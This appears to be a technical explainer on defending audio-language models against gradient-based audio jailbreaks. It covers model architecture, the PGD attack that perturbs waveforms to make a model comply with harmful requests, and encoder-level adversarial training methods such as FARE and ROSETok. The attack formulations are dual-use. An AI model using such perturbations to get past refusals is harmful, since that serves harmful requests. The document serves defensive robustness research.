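# Where to apply adversarial training in an audio-language model: encoder, adapter or whole model

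## How an audio-language model is built and where training can act

An audio-language model is a language model that accepts sound as well as text and answers in text. People use these models to transcribe recordings, ask questions aloud and identify what is happening in a recording. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker with access to a model's weights can often get round those refusals by adding a barely noticeable disturbance to the audio. The usual countermeasure is adversarial training, in which developers produce such disturbances themselves during training and adjust the weights until the model refuses anyway.

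An audio-language model consists of several networks connected in sequence, and adversarial training can update one or all of them. The placement is the choice of which weights to update. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout that most of these models share. An audio encoder, pretrained on sound, turns the recording into a sequence of vectors. A small module, called an adapter, connector or projector, fits these vectors to the language model's input. The language model, pretrained on text, then writes the answer. Vision-language models have the same layout with an image encoder in place of the audio encoder, and the published comparisons of placements used them rather than audio-language models.

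### The path of a spoken question

Call the encoder $E$, the adapter $P$ and the language model, or backbone, $F$. For a recording $x$ and a written instruction $t$, the model computes

$$h = E(x), \qquad a = P(h), \qquad y = F(a, t),$$

where $h$ is the sequence of audio features, $a$ the adapted sequence and $y$ the answer.

*Audio Flamingo Next* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2026), an open model from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, resamples a recording to 16,000 samples a second, so for a six-second spoken question $x$ is a list of 96,000 numbers. It then converts $x$ into a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds (600 columns here). The encoder, a descendant of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, turns the spectrogram into 50 vectors a second, each 1,280 numbers long. A pooling step halves the rate to 25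 a second, which leaves 150 vectors for the question. The adapter, a two-layer perceptron, maps each vector into the space in which the backbone, Qwen2.5-7B, represents pieces of text. The backbone then processes the 150 vectors as part of its prompt.

Every operation on this path, including the spectrogram computation, has a usable derivative. An attacker can therefore get the gradient they need by backpropagating from the answer to the individual samples of the waveform.

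The parts differ greatly in size. *Voxtral* (2025), the technical report on two open models from Mistral, reports 640 million parameters in the smaller model's encoder, 25 million in its adapter and 3.6 billion in its language decoder. The larger model has the same encoder, a 52-million-parameter adapter and a 22.9-billion-parameter decoder. The adapter holds less than one percent of each model's parameters.

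Adapters also differ in how far they shorten the sequence. Voxtral's adapter reduces 50 vectors a second to 12.5, a rate its developers chose after also trying 50, 25 and 6.25. *FireRedAudio* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, also produces 12.5 vectors a second. In the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), each encoder frame already covers about 160 milliseconds, or about 6.25 frames a second. The method of shortening can be simple. The baseline models in *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models* (2026) stack eight neighbouring vectors of 1,024 numbers into one of 8,192, then use a single affine map to reduce it to the 1,024 numbers that the language model expects.

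### Continuous features, discrete tokens and models without an encoder

All these models use continuous features, so a slightly different sound gives a slightly different vector. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of jailbreaks on twelve audio models, puts Qwen2-Audio and Freeze-Omni in this group. It contrasts them with models such as GLM-4-Voice and Spirit LM, which convert audio into discrete tokens drawn from a fixed list.

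Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, is a recent example of the discrete design (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). A separate codec cuts 24 kHz audio into blocks of 600 samples and assigns each block one of 4,096 codes, which gives 40 codes a second. The language model looks up each code in its embedding table, as it does with a text token, and no audio encoder runs in its forward pass. A small change to the sound either changes a code or has no effect, so an ordinary gradient cannot pass through the codec. Gradient attacks are therefore harder but still possible. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, lists one that works directly on the discrete tokens. Adversarial training of the encoder or adapter has no direct counterpart in such a model, because only a lookup table sits between the codec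 and the language model.

Other developers have dropped the encoder, and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family includes models with and without one. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the small E2B and E4B models have a 305-million-parameter audio encoder whose output goes to the language model without quantisation. The 12B model has no audio encoder and instead cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 samples and projects each chunk directly into the language model's input space.

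Encoder-only training cannot literally apply to the 12B model. Harwath and colleagues gave the model the same speech alongside different texts and images, and found that its internal representation of the audio hardly changed through the first 12 of its 48 layers (a similarity score well above 0.9). Those layers therefore behave much like an encoder. A developer could perhaps train them alone, but the same weights also process text, so this would lack the clean separation that makes encoder-only training attractive.

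### What a gradient-based jailbreak computes

A gradient-based jailbreak is an input change, computed from a model's gradients, that makes the model comply with a harmful request. For a spoken request $x$ it is the solution of an optimisation problem:

$$\delta^{\star} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(F(P(E(x+\delta)),\,t),\; y_{\text{aff}}\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the waveform, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any one sample. The target $y_{\text{aff}}$ is an affirmative answer. The loss $L$ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability.

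Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to approximate the solution. It repeats the step

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_k - \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L)\big),$$

in which every sample moves by $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips the result back inside the limit. Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025), in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, leave the projection out, because in their speech models even the unclipped attack stayed barely perceptible, with a signal-to-noise ratio above 50 decibels.

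Attackers differ in how much of the chain they can differentiate. A white-box attacker, such as anyone who downloads an open model, knows all the weights and can compute gradients through $F$, $P$ and $E$ together. An encoder-only attacker has the weights of $E$ but no gradients from the backbone, and looks for a $\delta$ that changes the features $E(x+\delta)$ in a way that helps the attack. Feng and colleagues describe one encoder-level attack and class it as gray-box. This scenario is realistic because many models start from the same public network. Voxtral and FireRedAudio, for example, both take their encoder from Whisper large-v3, although further training can make the copies differ.

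There are other threats besides these two attackers. In the survey's own tests, an attack that uses no gradients and only varies the voice, accent, emotion and language of the request got unsafe answers to 46% of harmful requests, averaged over ten open models. Training against small waveform changes is not designed to stop this kind of attack.

### Adversarial training as two nested problems

Write $f_\theta(x,t)$ for the whole chain $F(P(E(x)),t)$ with weights $\theta$, and $y_{\text{ref}}$ for a refusal. Adversarial training against jailbreaks then solves

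$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,t,\,y_{\text{ref}})}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta,\,t),\; y_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big].$$

The maximisation is the inner attack, which searches for the change to the sound that makes a refusal least likely under the current weights. The outer minimisation updates the weights to make the refusal likely again on the altered sound. Each update changes the model, so a perturbation from an earlier batch soon becomes outdated and the search starts again.

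In practice, training can differ slightly from the formula. Alexos and colleagues, for instance, use an affirmative answer as the target for the inner attack and a refusal as the target for the outer training step.

### Whose weights, and which loss

The min-max formula hides two separate decisions, and the word "placement" easily blurs them. The first is which weights $\theta$ stands for: those of $E$, of $P$, of $F$ (often through LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to frozen matrices) or of several together. The other decision concerns the loss inside the inner attack, which need not sit at the answer. A developer can measure it at the encoder's output as feature drift,

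$$\|E(x+\delta) - E(x)\|,$$

and then the attack never runs the backbone. Feature-matching training of the encoder works like this.

Gradients can pass through a frozen network. In the first pass of Voxtral's pretraining, which used no adversarial examples, the developers froze the encoder and decoder and trained only the adapter, even though the model's text predictions came from the frozen decoder. Adversarial training can likewise update one component using a loss computed at the output of another, so "we adversarially trained the adapter" can describe quite different procedures.

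| Weights updated | Where the attack's loss sits | Parts the attack's gradient crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Encoder output (feature drift) | $E$ |
| Encoder | Final answer | $F$, $P$, $E$ |
| Adapter | Adapter output (drift of adapted features) | $P$, $E$ |
| Adapter | Final answer | $F$, $P$, $E$ |
| Backbone, e.g. through LoRA | Final answer | $F$, $P$, $E$ |

An attack that targets the adapted features can use any sound that moves them away from their clean values, whether or not the answer becomes harmful, so the developer can train on ordinary speech without paired refusals. An attack that targets the final answer uses all of its allowed perturbation $\varepsilon$ on changes that affect the reply, but training against it requires harmful requests paired with refusals.

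If a developer trains only the adapter but measures drift at the output of a frozen encoder, the worst $\delta$ does not depend on the adapter. The developer could compute it once and store it, which saves compute, but the attack is not tailored to the adapter's weaknesses.

### Grounds for comparing placements

Four criteria matter for the choice: reuse, preserved refusals, compute cost and resistance to white-box attack.

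Developers already reuse trained encoders in other models. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) connects the fine-tuned encoder of Audio Flamingo 3 to a language model through two-layer adapters, while *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) tries five frozen encoders in the same model position, followed by a trainable projector. A plug-in encoder must meet a stricter requirement. It goes into an existing model whose adapter and backbone stay unchanged, so its features for clean sound must stay close to those of the encoder it replaces.

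Preserved refusals are the harmful requests that the model still declines after the training, with or without an attack. The usual measure is the safety rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a response judged safe. Refusals that a backbone learned from text do not automatically extend to speech. Peng and colleagues gave LLaMA-Omni, an open speech model, 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak technique, and the attack success rate was 2% for text and 66% for speech. They attribute the gap to insufficient safety alignment for audio. The safety rate should be reported alongside the refusal rate on harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would have a perfect safety rate. In tests by Feng and colleagues, a defensive system prompt cut attack success sharply but raised refusals of benign requests from 17% to 46%.

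The compute needed for adversarial training depends mainly on the inner attack. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through every part of the model between the waveform and the loss, so a 30-step attack needs 30 of each before a single weight update. In the smaller Voxtral model, an attack on the encoder's output involves running 640 million parameters, while an attack on the answer involves running more than 4 billion. The number of weights being trained matters much less, so training a 25-million-parameter adapter against the final answer takes nearly as much compute per attack step as training the backbone.

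A test of resistance to white-box attack has to run gradients through the whole finished model, whatever loss the developer used in training. It also has to use enough attack steps. Alexos and colleagues trained with 30 or 50, but found that the safety of most of their models levelled off only at about 100. An encoder trained against feature drift can show little drift and still fail this test if the drift that remains lies in a direction that the adapter and backbone amplify.

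## Adversarially training the audio encoder alone

Training only the encoder leaves the adapter and backbone unchanged. If the new encoder turns a disturbed recording into nearly the same features as the clean one, the backbone receives nearly the same input and should refuse as before. The standard method, FARE ("fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings"), comes from work on images. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) used it to fine-tune the image encoder of CLIP, which maps pictures and captions into a common space and supplies the encoder for many vision-language models.

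### Feature matching step by step

FARE's loss compares only features, so the procedure barely changes when the input is a recording instead of an image. For an audio encoder, it would work as follows.

1. Before training, the developer copies the encoder and freezes the copy, $E_0$.
2. For each recording $x$ in a batch, the frozen copy computes the clean features $E_0(x)$, which serve as the target.
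3. PGD looks for the disturbance $\delta$, within the limit $\varepsilon$, that moves the trained encoder's output furthest from that target.
4. The optimiser updates the trained encoder so that its output on $x+\delta$ moves back towards the target. The next batch starts a new search against the updated weights.

After training, the developer discards the copy and puts the new encoder in the old one's place. With $E_\theta$ for the encoder in training, the whole procedure minimises

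$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|E_\theta(x+\delta)-E_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

At the start of training, $E_\theta$ and $E_0$ are identical, so at $\delta=0$ the distance and its gradient are both zero. The search therefore has to begin from a small random disturbance.

Schlarmann and colleagues ran 10 PGD steps per batch and trained two versions, with perturbations limited to 2/255 and 4/255 of the pixel range. Two passes over ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were enough. They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

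Feature matching needs no harmful requests or transcripts because its loss contains no answers, refusals or text. It can use any collection of recordings that resembles the audio the model will receive in use. Otherwise, quality may suffer. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) put a FARE-trained encoder into an image generator that takes a photograph of a face as part of its prompt, and the generated faces then resembled the photograph less. The suggested reason is that ImageNet, which was used to train the encoder, contains few faces. An audio encoder fine-tuned only on read English could similarly lose quality on music or accented speech.

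The inner attack already exists for speech. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) describes a PGD attack on wav2vec 2.0, a speech encoder pretrained on unlabelled recordings. The attack maximises the squared distance between the features of clean and altered speech, and it needs no transcript, just as FARE needs no labels.

Applying this method to audio requires deciding which encoder outputs the loss should compare. CLIP's encoder produces a summary vector, called the class token, and one vector for each image patch. Schlarmann and colleagues computed their loss on the class token only, although the language models in their tests take the patch vectors as input. Including all the vectors took more memory and brought no improvement. *Mind the Trojan Horse* likewise found that FARE protected a generator that uses the patch vectors. Whisper-type encoders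 have no class token, so a developer has to match either every frame or some average of them. Averaging over time is risky because a shift in one frame can cancel an opposite shift in the next, leaving the loss unchanged even though the backbone receives both shifts. Matching every frame avoids this but makes the target larger.

### How closely the new encoder follows the old one

The loss protects clean features as well as disturbed ones. Zero is among the permitted disturbances, so if $D$ is the worst squared distance for a recording, the clean features can have moved by at most $\sqrt{D}$:

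$$\|E_\theta(x)-E_0(x)\|_2\le\sqrt{D},\qquad \|E_\theta(x+\delta)-E_\theta(x)\|_2\le 2\sqrt{D}.$$

The second inequality follows from the first by the triangle inequality and limits the feature drift. With $D=0.04$, the clean features have moved by at most 0.2 and the drift is at most 0.4. Both limits hold for the true maximum, but PGD finds only a lower estimate of it.

TeCoA, an earlier method, lacks this anchor. It trains CLIP's encoder to classify adversarially perturbed ImageNet images correctly by their cosine similarity to the class names. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, so training can freely change the length of the feature vectors. A language model connected to the encoder is affected by that length too, and it was not trained on the rescaled features.

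Schlarmann and colleagues compared the encoders on 13 image collections that neither method had used in training. Both FARE and TeCoA were trained with a perturbation limit of 4/255. On clean images, the original CLIP averaged 73.1% accuracy, FARE 61.1% and TeCoA 54.2%. Under attack at the same limit, the original's accuracy fell to zero, while FARE's was 32.4% and TeCoA's 31.9%. The anchor therefore gave FARE about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at nearly equal robustness, but FARE was still twelve points below the original CLIP on clean images.

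*LORE* (2025), another image method, addresses this loss. Its experiments show that this kind of adversarial fine-tuning quickly moves the features of clean inputs away from their reference values. LORE adds an explicit constraint that keeps these features close to the reference values throughout training. A plug-in audio encoder would benefit from the same constraint.

In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) replaced the squared distance with negative cosine similarity, arguing that squared distance carries little information in high-dimensional spaces because all points lie about equally far apart. They also dropped the frozen copy. A single encoder processes both the clean and the attacked image, and each output in turn serves as a fixed target for the other, which keeps the encoder from collapsing to one constant output.

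This design is weak because its loss doesn't tie the encoder to its original features. If training rotated or rescaled all the features together, the loss would stay the same, but a frozen adapter could no longer use them. Hossain and Imteaj's encoder still worked when they swapped it into models with frozen adapters and language models. They fine-tuned it briefly at a low learning rate, which may have kept its features close to the originals. For audio, a developer who wants a plug-in encoder has good reason to prefer the design that uses the frozen copy.

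### From feature drift to a refusal

Small drift is useful only if it keeps the model refusing. Let the refusal margin $m$ be the amount by which the model's score for refusing exceeds its score for complying. Suppose that the adapter and backbone can change this margin by at most $K$ per unit of feature drift $d$. Then

$$m(x+\delta)\;\ge\;m(x)-K\,d.$$

If a spoken request has a margin of 4 and $K=2$, a drift of 1.5 can lower the margin by at most 3. That leaves a margin of at least 1, so no disturbance that causes this much drift can flip the refusal. The same guarantee holds for any drift below 2, in any direction.

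The guarantee depends on the length of the recording, because $d$ is a distance over all frames together. If each of $n$ frames drifts by the same amount $r$, the total drift is $d=r\sqrt{n}$. With $r=0.15$, the total is 1.5 over 100 frames and 3.0 over 400, which are clips of two and eight seconds at the 50 frames a second of a Whisper-type encoder. On the longer clip the margin could fall by 6, more than the 4 available, so the small drift per frame no longer guarantees a refusal, though the model may well still refuse. In this example the guarantee holds up to 177 frames, or about three and a half seconds.

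A developer could easily overlook this because many training losses average over frames, and the average squared drift is 0.0225 for both clips. Training would have to halve the drift per frame in the eight-second clip to give it the same guarantee as the two-second one.

The constant $K$ is also less dependable than it appears in the example. A function is Lipschitz if there is a fixed upper limit on how much its output changes per unit change in its input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product self-attention, the core operation of a language model, is not Lipschitz when its inputs are unbounded. A value such as 2 can therefore hold only within a limited region around the clean features.

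Even within a bounded region, the ceiling grows with the number of vectors $n$, in the worst case as $\sqrt{n}$ and on real data at least as fast as $n^{1/4}$, according to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023). If $K$ followed the slower rate, going from 100 to 400 frames would raise it from 2 to about 2.8, and the possible loss of margin on the eight-second clip would be 8.5 instead of 6. Long recordings thus weaken the guarantee by increasing both the total drift and the backbone's sensitivity.

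These are worst-case figures, and most disturbances do far less damage. But a white-box attacker uses gradients to find disturbances that come close to the worst case.

### Robust encoders for sound and speech

*RLBind* (2025) applied FARE's objective to the audio encoder of LanguageBind, which maps several kinds of input into a space shared with text. It tested the encoder on classifying everyday sounds from the ESC-50 dataset, a simpler task than refusing spoken requests. The version trained at a limit of 2/255 correctly classified 88.25% of clean clips and 38.5% of clips attacked at that limit. Training at 4/255 lowered these figures to 83.75% and 26.25%, so developers cannot assume that settings from images carry over to audio.

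The speech method most similar to FARE is ROSETok. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* to defend against an attack they had also designed. A speech tokenizer consists of an encoder and a quantiser that converts the encoder's features into discrete codes. Most tests of ROSETok's usefulness to a language model use the encoder's continuous features, before quantisation, so they are also relevant to models that never use codes.

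The attack, T-SemAttack, changes a waveform so that its features point in a different direction from the clean ones. It targets four feature extractors at once, including the encoders of Whisper and HuBERT, another widely used speech model, in the hope that the change will also work on systems whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues traced how the change grows inside S3Tokenizer, one of the four. The waveform changed by 15% of its own size, the spectrogram by 77% and the encoder's output by 152%, drift on a scale that a robust encoder has to prevent.

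ROSETok's training had two stages. In the first, the encoder received speech with added Gaussian noise (unoptimised random noise). The whole tokenizer learned to reconstruct the clean recording, and at the same time the encoder learned to produce features with the same direction as those of a frozen Whisper large-v3 encoder. This second task is distillation, with Whisper as the teacher. It resembles FARE's matching of clean features, except that the target comes from a different network and the loss is based on cosine similarity.

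In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues introduced attacks by altering 2,000 utterances from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English, with T-SemAttack. They fine-tuned the tokenizer on the altered audio, again using the clean audio and the teacher's features for it as targets. They cut the learning rate by a factor of 20 so that the tokenizer would keep what it had learned.

As described, the attacked recordings were fixed before fine-tuning began. T-SemAttack computed them with gradients from its own set of encoders, so the training lacks the inner attack of true adversarial training. With 64 recordings in a batch and 2,000 steps, it would pass over each attacked utterance about 64 times. The tokenizer can learn to undo these particular perturbations while new weaknesses specific to its own weights remain undetected.

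For the main test, Zhang and colleagues connected each tokenizer to a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, trained it on clean speech and measured how well it recognised the intent of spoken commands. The comparison included *StableToken* (2025), a tokenizer designed to keep its codes stable under noise, and DAC, the audio codec that ROSETok's architecture builds on. Scores are out of 100.

| Tokenizer | Clean speech | Gaussian noise | T-SemAttack |
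|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 25.1 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, first stage only | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, both stages | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken lost almost nothing under Gaussian noise but more than 60 points under the attack, which shows that testing with random noise can miss a serious weakness to attacks. ROSETok's first stage, which used no attacked examples, already did much better under attack. The second stage raised the score under attack by 15.5 points but lowered it by 3.6 under Gaussian noise. It also raised a standard measure of the intelligibility of reconstructed speech from 0.842 to 0.903 under attack, while the value for clean speech fell from 0.966 to 0.945.

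Smaller training runs show where the robustness comes from. Removing noisy inputs from training lowered the score for recognising commands in noisy speech from 60.0 to 11.4, but raised the score on clean speech from 61.1 to 69.3. Without distillation, both scores fell below 8. With HuBERT instead of Whisper as the teacher, the tokenizer reconstructed speech equally well, but its score on commands was 31.5 rather than 73.9. So the target features need to contain what the language model will use. FARE meets this condition automatically, because its target is the encoder that the language model already uses.

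None of this is evidence about jailbreaks. The tests measure how well commands are understood and speech is reconstructed, and T-SemAttack aims to cause wrong transcriptions, not harmful answers. The paper also reports no attack that uses ROSETok's own gradients, which a white-box attacker would try first. T-SemAttack's signal-to-noise ratio is around 16 to 18 decibels, which Zhang and colleagues compare to the background noise of a café or street, whereas the jailbreaks of Alexos and colleagues were barely perceptible. Zhang and colleagues caution that ROSETok is not a complete mitigation and that its robustness depends on the training data and the threat model.

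### Why small drift can still end in compliance

Even a true inner attack on the encoder has a blind spot, because feature drift has a direction as well as a size. For a small drift $\Delta h$, the change in the refusal margin is approximately

$$\Delta m\approx g\cdot\Delta h,\qquad g=\nabla_h m,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the features. Computing $g$ requires the adapter and the backbone, and feature matching runs neither.

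Suppose $g$ has length 2, as in the earlier example. A drift of length 1 directly against $g$ lowers the margin by 2, while a drift of length 3 at right angles to $g$ leaves it almost unchanged. The inner attack selects the second drift because its squared distance is larger (9 rather than 1), so the weight update works on reducing a harmless drift. An attacker with the whole model would choose the first. The model would still refuse a request with a margin of 4, but it would answer one that it only narrowly refuses, with a margin of 1.5.

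Measurements on images show the same mismatch between how far an attack moves the features and how much meaning it removes. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, attacked 10,000 images with several objectives and measured how similar the resulting CLIP features were to those of the clean image and of a written caption. Clean images had an average similarity of 0.313 to their captions. FARE's attack moved the features furthest from the clean image, to a similarity of 0.271, and lowered caption similarity to 0.157. An attack aimed at the caption moved the features much less, to a similarity of 0.576 with the clean image, but lowered caption similarity further, to 0.100.

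Waseda and colleagues then trained an encoder against an attack that combines both aims. It was more robust on average across 16 image collections than encoders trained with FARE or with class labels. In RLBind's audio results, adding a second training stage that aligns the features across modalities also improved on the FARE stage alone. The geometric argument applies to audio as well as images, but both tests used classification, and neither measured how much of an audio encoder's remaining drift points towards compliance.

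A developer can remove the blind spot by computing the inner attack's loss at the final answer while still updating only the encoder, so that the attack's search includes $g$. But this gives up most of feature matching's advantages: training on unlabelled speech, attack steps that need little compute, and an encoder not tailored to one backbone.

Reducing drift also cannot fix the original model's mistakes on clean speech, because the frozen copy supplies the target and a perfectly trained encoder would reproduce them. LLaMA-Omni, for example, complied with most of the harmful requests that Peng and colleagues gave it as plain speech. The refusal margin for those requests is negative from the start, and feature matching would train the encoder to keep it negative.

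## Reusing one frozen robust encoder in several models

Developers can reuse a robust encoder by swapping it into an existing model and changing nothing else, or by building a new model around it, retraining the adapter and usually the backbone. Swapping takes almost no extra work, but it works only if the encoder meets a strict condition.

### When an old adapter can read a new encoder

An adapter learns to translate the features of one particular encoder, $E_0$. A plug-in encoder $E_\theta$ must therefore give it nearly the same clean features:

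$$E_\theta(x)\approx E_0(x)\quad\text{for ordinary recordings } x.$$

How close the robust encoder's clean features must be to the original encoder's depends on the adapter, so the same robust encoder can fit one model and disturb another. A linear adapter with matrix $W$ passes the difference to the backbone as $W(E_\theta(x)-E_0(x))$. A shift of 0.2 in the clean features remains at most 0.2 if $W$ can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 1, but it can grow to 1.0 if $W$ can stretch a vector fivefold.

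If the adapter is retrained, the new encoder's features only have to contain the information that the backbone needs, in a form that an adapter can learn to decode. Suppose the new encoder outputs the same two numbers as the old one but in reverse order, (4, 3) instead of (3, 4). A frozen adapter would process them in the wrong order, but a retrained one could learn the new order and give the backbone the same input as before. The same holds for any invertible linear change $R$ of the features, because the adapter $WR^{-1}$ undoes it.

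Schlarmann and colleagues point out that retraining the connecting module could correct the arbitrary rescaling that TeCoA causes. TeCoA also distorts concepts missing from its training labels, and they see no easy way to fix that.

Robust CLIP replaces the original CLIP image encoder in two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, with the same FARE encoder and leaves the adapters and language models unchanged. The two models have different language models and connect them to the encoder differently.

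The tests covered captioning images and answering questions about them. The captioning score, CIDEr, compares the words and short phrases in a generated caption with those in several captions that people wrote for the same image. Matches that are rare across the collection get more weight, so "fire hydrant" counts for more than "a man". Good models can score above 100, since CIDEr isn't a percentage. The table shows averages over two captioning and two question-answering collections. Both robust encoders were trained at a limit of 4/255.

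| Model | Encoder | Clean images | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| LLaVA | TeCoA | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA | FARE | 65.0 | 26.3 |
| OpenFlamingo | Original CLIP | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| OpenFlamingo | TeCoA | 41.9 | 13.7 |
| OpenFlamingo | FARE | 47.5 | 14.3 |

The FARE encoder made both models much more robust, though not equally. Under attack, LLaVA kept about 40% of its clean score and OpenFlamingo about 30%. Two models with the same encoder have the same feature drift $d$ on a given input, but each has its own margin $m$ and its own sensitivity $K$ to that drift. Refusals would depend on the same three quantities, so a developer who reuses a robust encoder in a second audio model has to test that model separately.

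### Swapping compared with building around a new encoder

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared encoders that had to stay close to CLIP with encoders that did not. They tested each one in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 images from each of two captioning and four question-answering datasets.

The strongest attack allowed pixel changes of up to 8/255, twice the limit used to train the FARE encoder. It ran 100 steps against several correct captions or answers, then ran again at higher numerical precision on the images where it had failed.

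| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| FARE | ImageNet, tied to CLIP's features | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet classification only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-H | Web-scale image-text pairs, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
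| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web-scale image-text pairs only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

Captions are scored by CIDEr and answers to questions by percentage accuracy. Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L's captioning score was more than three times FARE's, and it also lost less performance on clean images. Its network is the same size as CLIP's and FARE's, so size does not explain the gap. It also reported objects that were not in the picture less often than FARE did. On a benchmark for this error, it scored 83.4 out of 100, compared with 77.1 for FARE and 86.4 for the original CLIP.

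The paper is inconsistent about whether the FARE model was made just by swapping in the FARE encoder. Its abstract calls the methods tied to CLIP "plug-and-play baselines", but its results section says all the models were trained with LLaVA's standard two-stage procedure. The first stage trains the adapter alone, and the second trains the adapter and the backbone together, here with LoRA on the backbone.

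In an additional experiment, Malik and colleagues used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, and the FARE model's score on clean images from the COCO captioning collection rose from 108.7 to 117.9. Under a simpler attack at 8/255, it scored 46.7, slightly less than the 48.6 it reached with the standard procedure. AdvXL-G, a larger version of AdvXL-H, scored 75.6 in the same experiment. Retraining around FARE therefore recovered some clean quality but no robustness, so a poor fit between adapter and encoder cannot be the main reason for the gap.

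Malik and colleagues argue that requiring an encoder to stay close to CLIP puts a hard ceiling on its robustness. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the encoders also differ in the scale of their training. FARE briefly fine-tunes a pretrained encoder on ImageNet, whereas AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on adversarial images throughout its web-scale pretraining. The ViT-B/16 encoder did not have to stay close to CLIP and still did worse than FARE, although it is a smaller network trained only on image class labels. A fair test would train an encoder at web scale while keeping its clean features close to CLIP's.

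No encoder in the audio studies discussed so far has had adversarial pretraining on that scale. ROSETok comes closest in the amount of data. Zhang and colleagues trained its first stage on about 96,700 hours of English and Chinese speech, but with random noise instead of attacks.

### Screening encoders before building a model

Training a complete model around every candidate encoder would take a lot of compute, so Malik and colleagues first run a smaller test. They freeze the robust encoder $E_r$ and fit a linear map $W$ from its features to CLIP's. They then attack the combination $W E_r$ with 10 PGD steps at a limit of 1/255 and check whether it still classifies images correctly by comparing its features with CLIP's text features. High accuracy indicates that the robust features contain the information in CLIP's features in a form that a linear map can recover.

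AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did well in this test, while encoders trained only on ImageNet did poorly. The full LLaVA models ranked the same way. This is weak evidence that the test predicts how full models will rank, because only three of the robust encoders in its published results were also used in LLaVA. Those three do not include AdvXLCLIP-L, which Malik and colleagues chose for their later experiments.

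The map $W$ could also help with swaps, though Malik and colleagues use it only for screening. If $W E_r(x)$ is close enough to $E_0(x)$, the robust encoder and the map together meet the swap condition, even though the encoder alone does not. Their main text fits $W$ with a cosine loss, while the algorithm in their appendix minimises the squared distance. A swap would need the squared distance because, like TeCoA's loss, a cosine loss does not constrain the length of the vectors.

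An audio version of the test would need a different way of scoring, because Whisper's encoder does not share a feature space with written labels the way CLIP's does. Whisper does have a decoder that turns its features into a transcript, so a developer could map a robust encoder's features to Whisper's, pass them to that decoder and count the transcription errors under attack. A low error count would show that the words can still be transcribed under attack, but the developer would still have to test refusals in the full model.

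Malik and colleagues also tried AdvXLCLIP-L in OpenFlamingo-7B, which feeds image features into its language model through cross-attention, whereas LLaVA uses a projection. Its average score over clean and attacked images was higher than CLIP's and FARE's on every task. This suggests that the encoder's advantage does not depend on LLaVA's design. Nothing in AdvXLCLIP-L's training keeps its features close to CLIP's, however, so the result is not evidence that it can replace CLIP in a model already trained with CLIP.

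### What limits a swap in audio models

All these comparisons used images. The reasoning behind the swap condition applies equally to sound, since an audio adapter also takes the features of one particular encoder as input. But audio models differ in several ways that make it harder for them to share a replacement encoder.

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo could use the same FARE encoder because both had kept CLIP's encoder frozen. Developers of audio-language models often train the encoder further, so a robust encoder trained to match the public Whisper encoder may not match the encoder in either of two models that started from Whisper. In that case, the developer would have to train a separate robust encoder for each model, using that model's own encoder as the frozen copy $E_0$.

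Matching features only at the encoder's last layer lets earlier layers change, as long as later layers compensate. An adapter that reads a middle layer, or a mixture of layers, would then receive features that the loss did not constrain. To serve several such models, the loss would have to include every layer that any of their adapters reads. The robust encoder must also output vectors of the same size and at the same rate as the original encoder.

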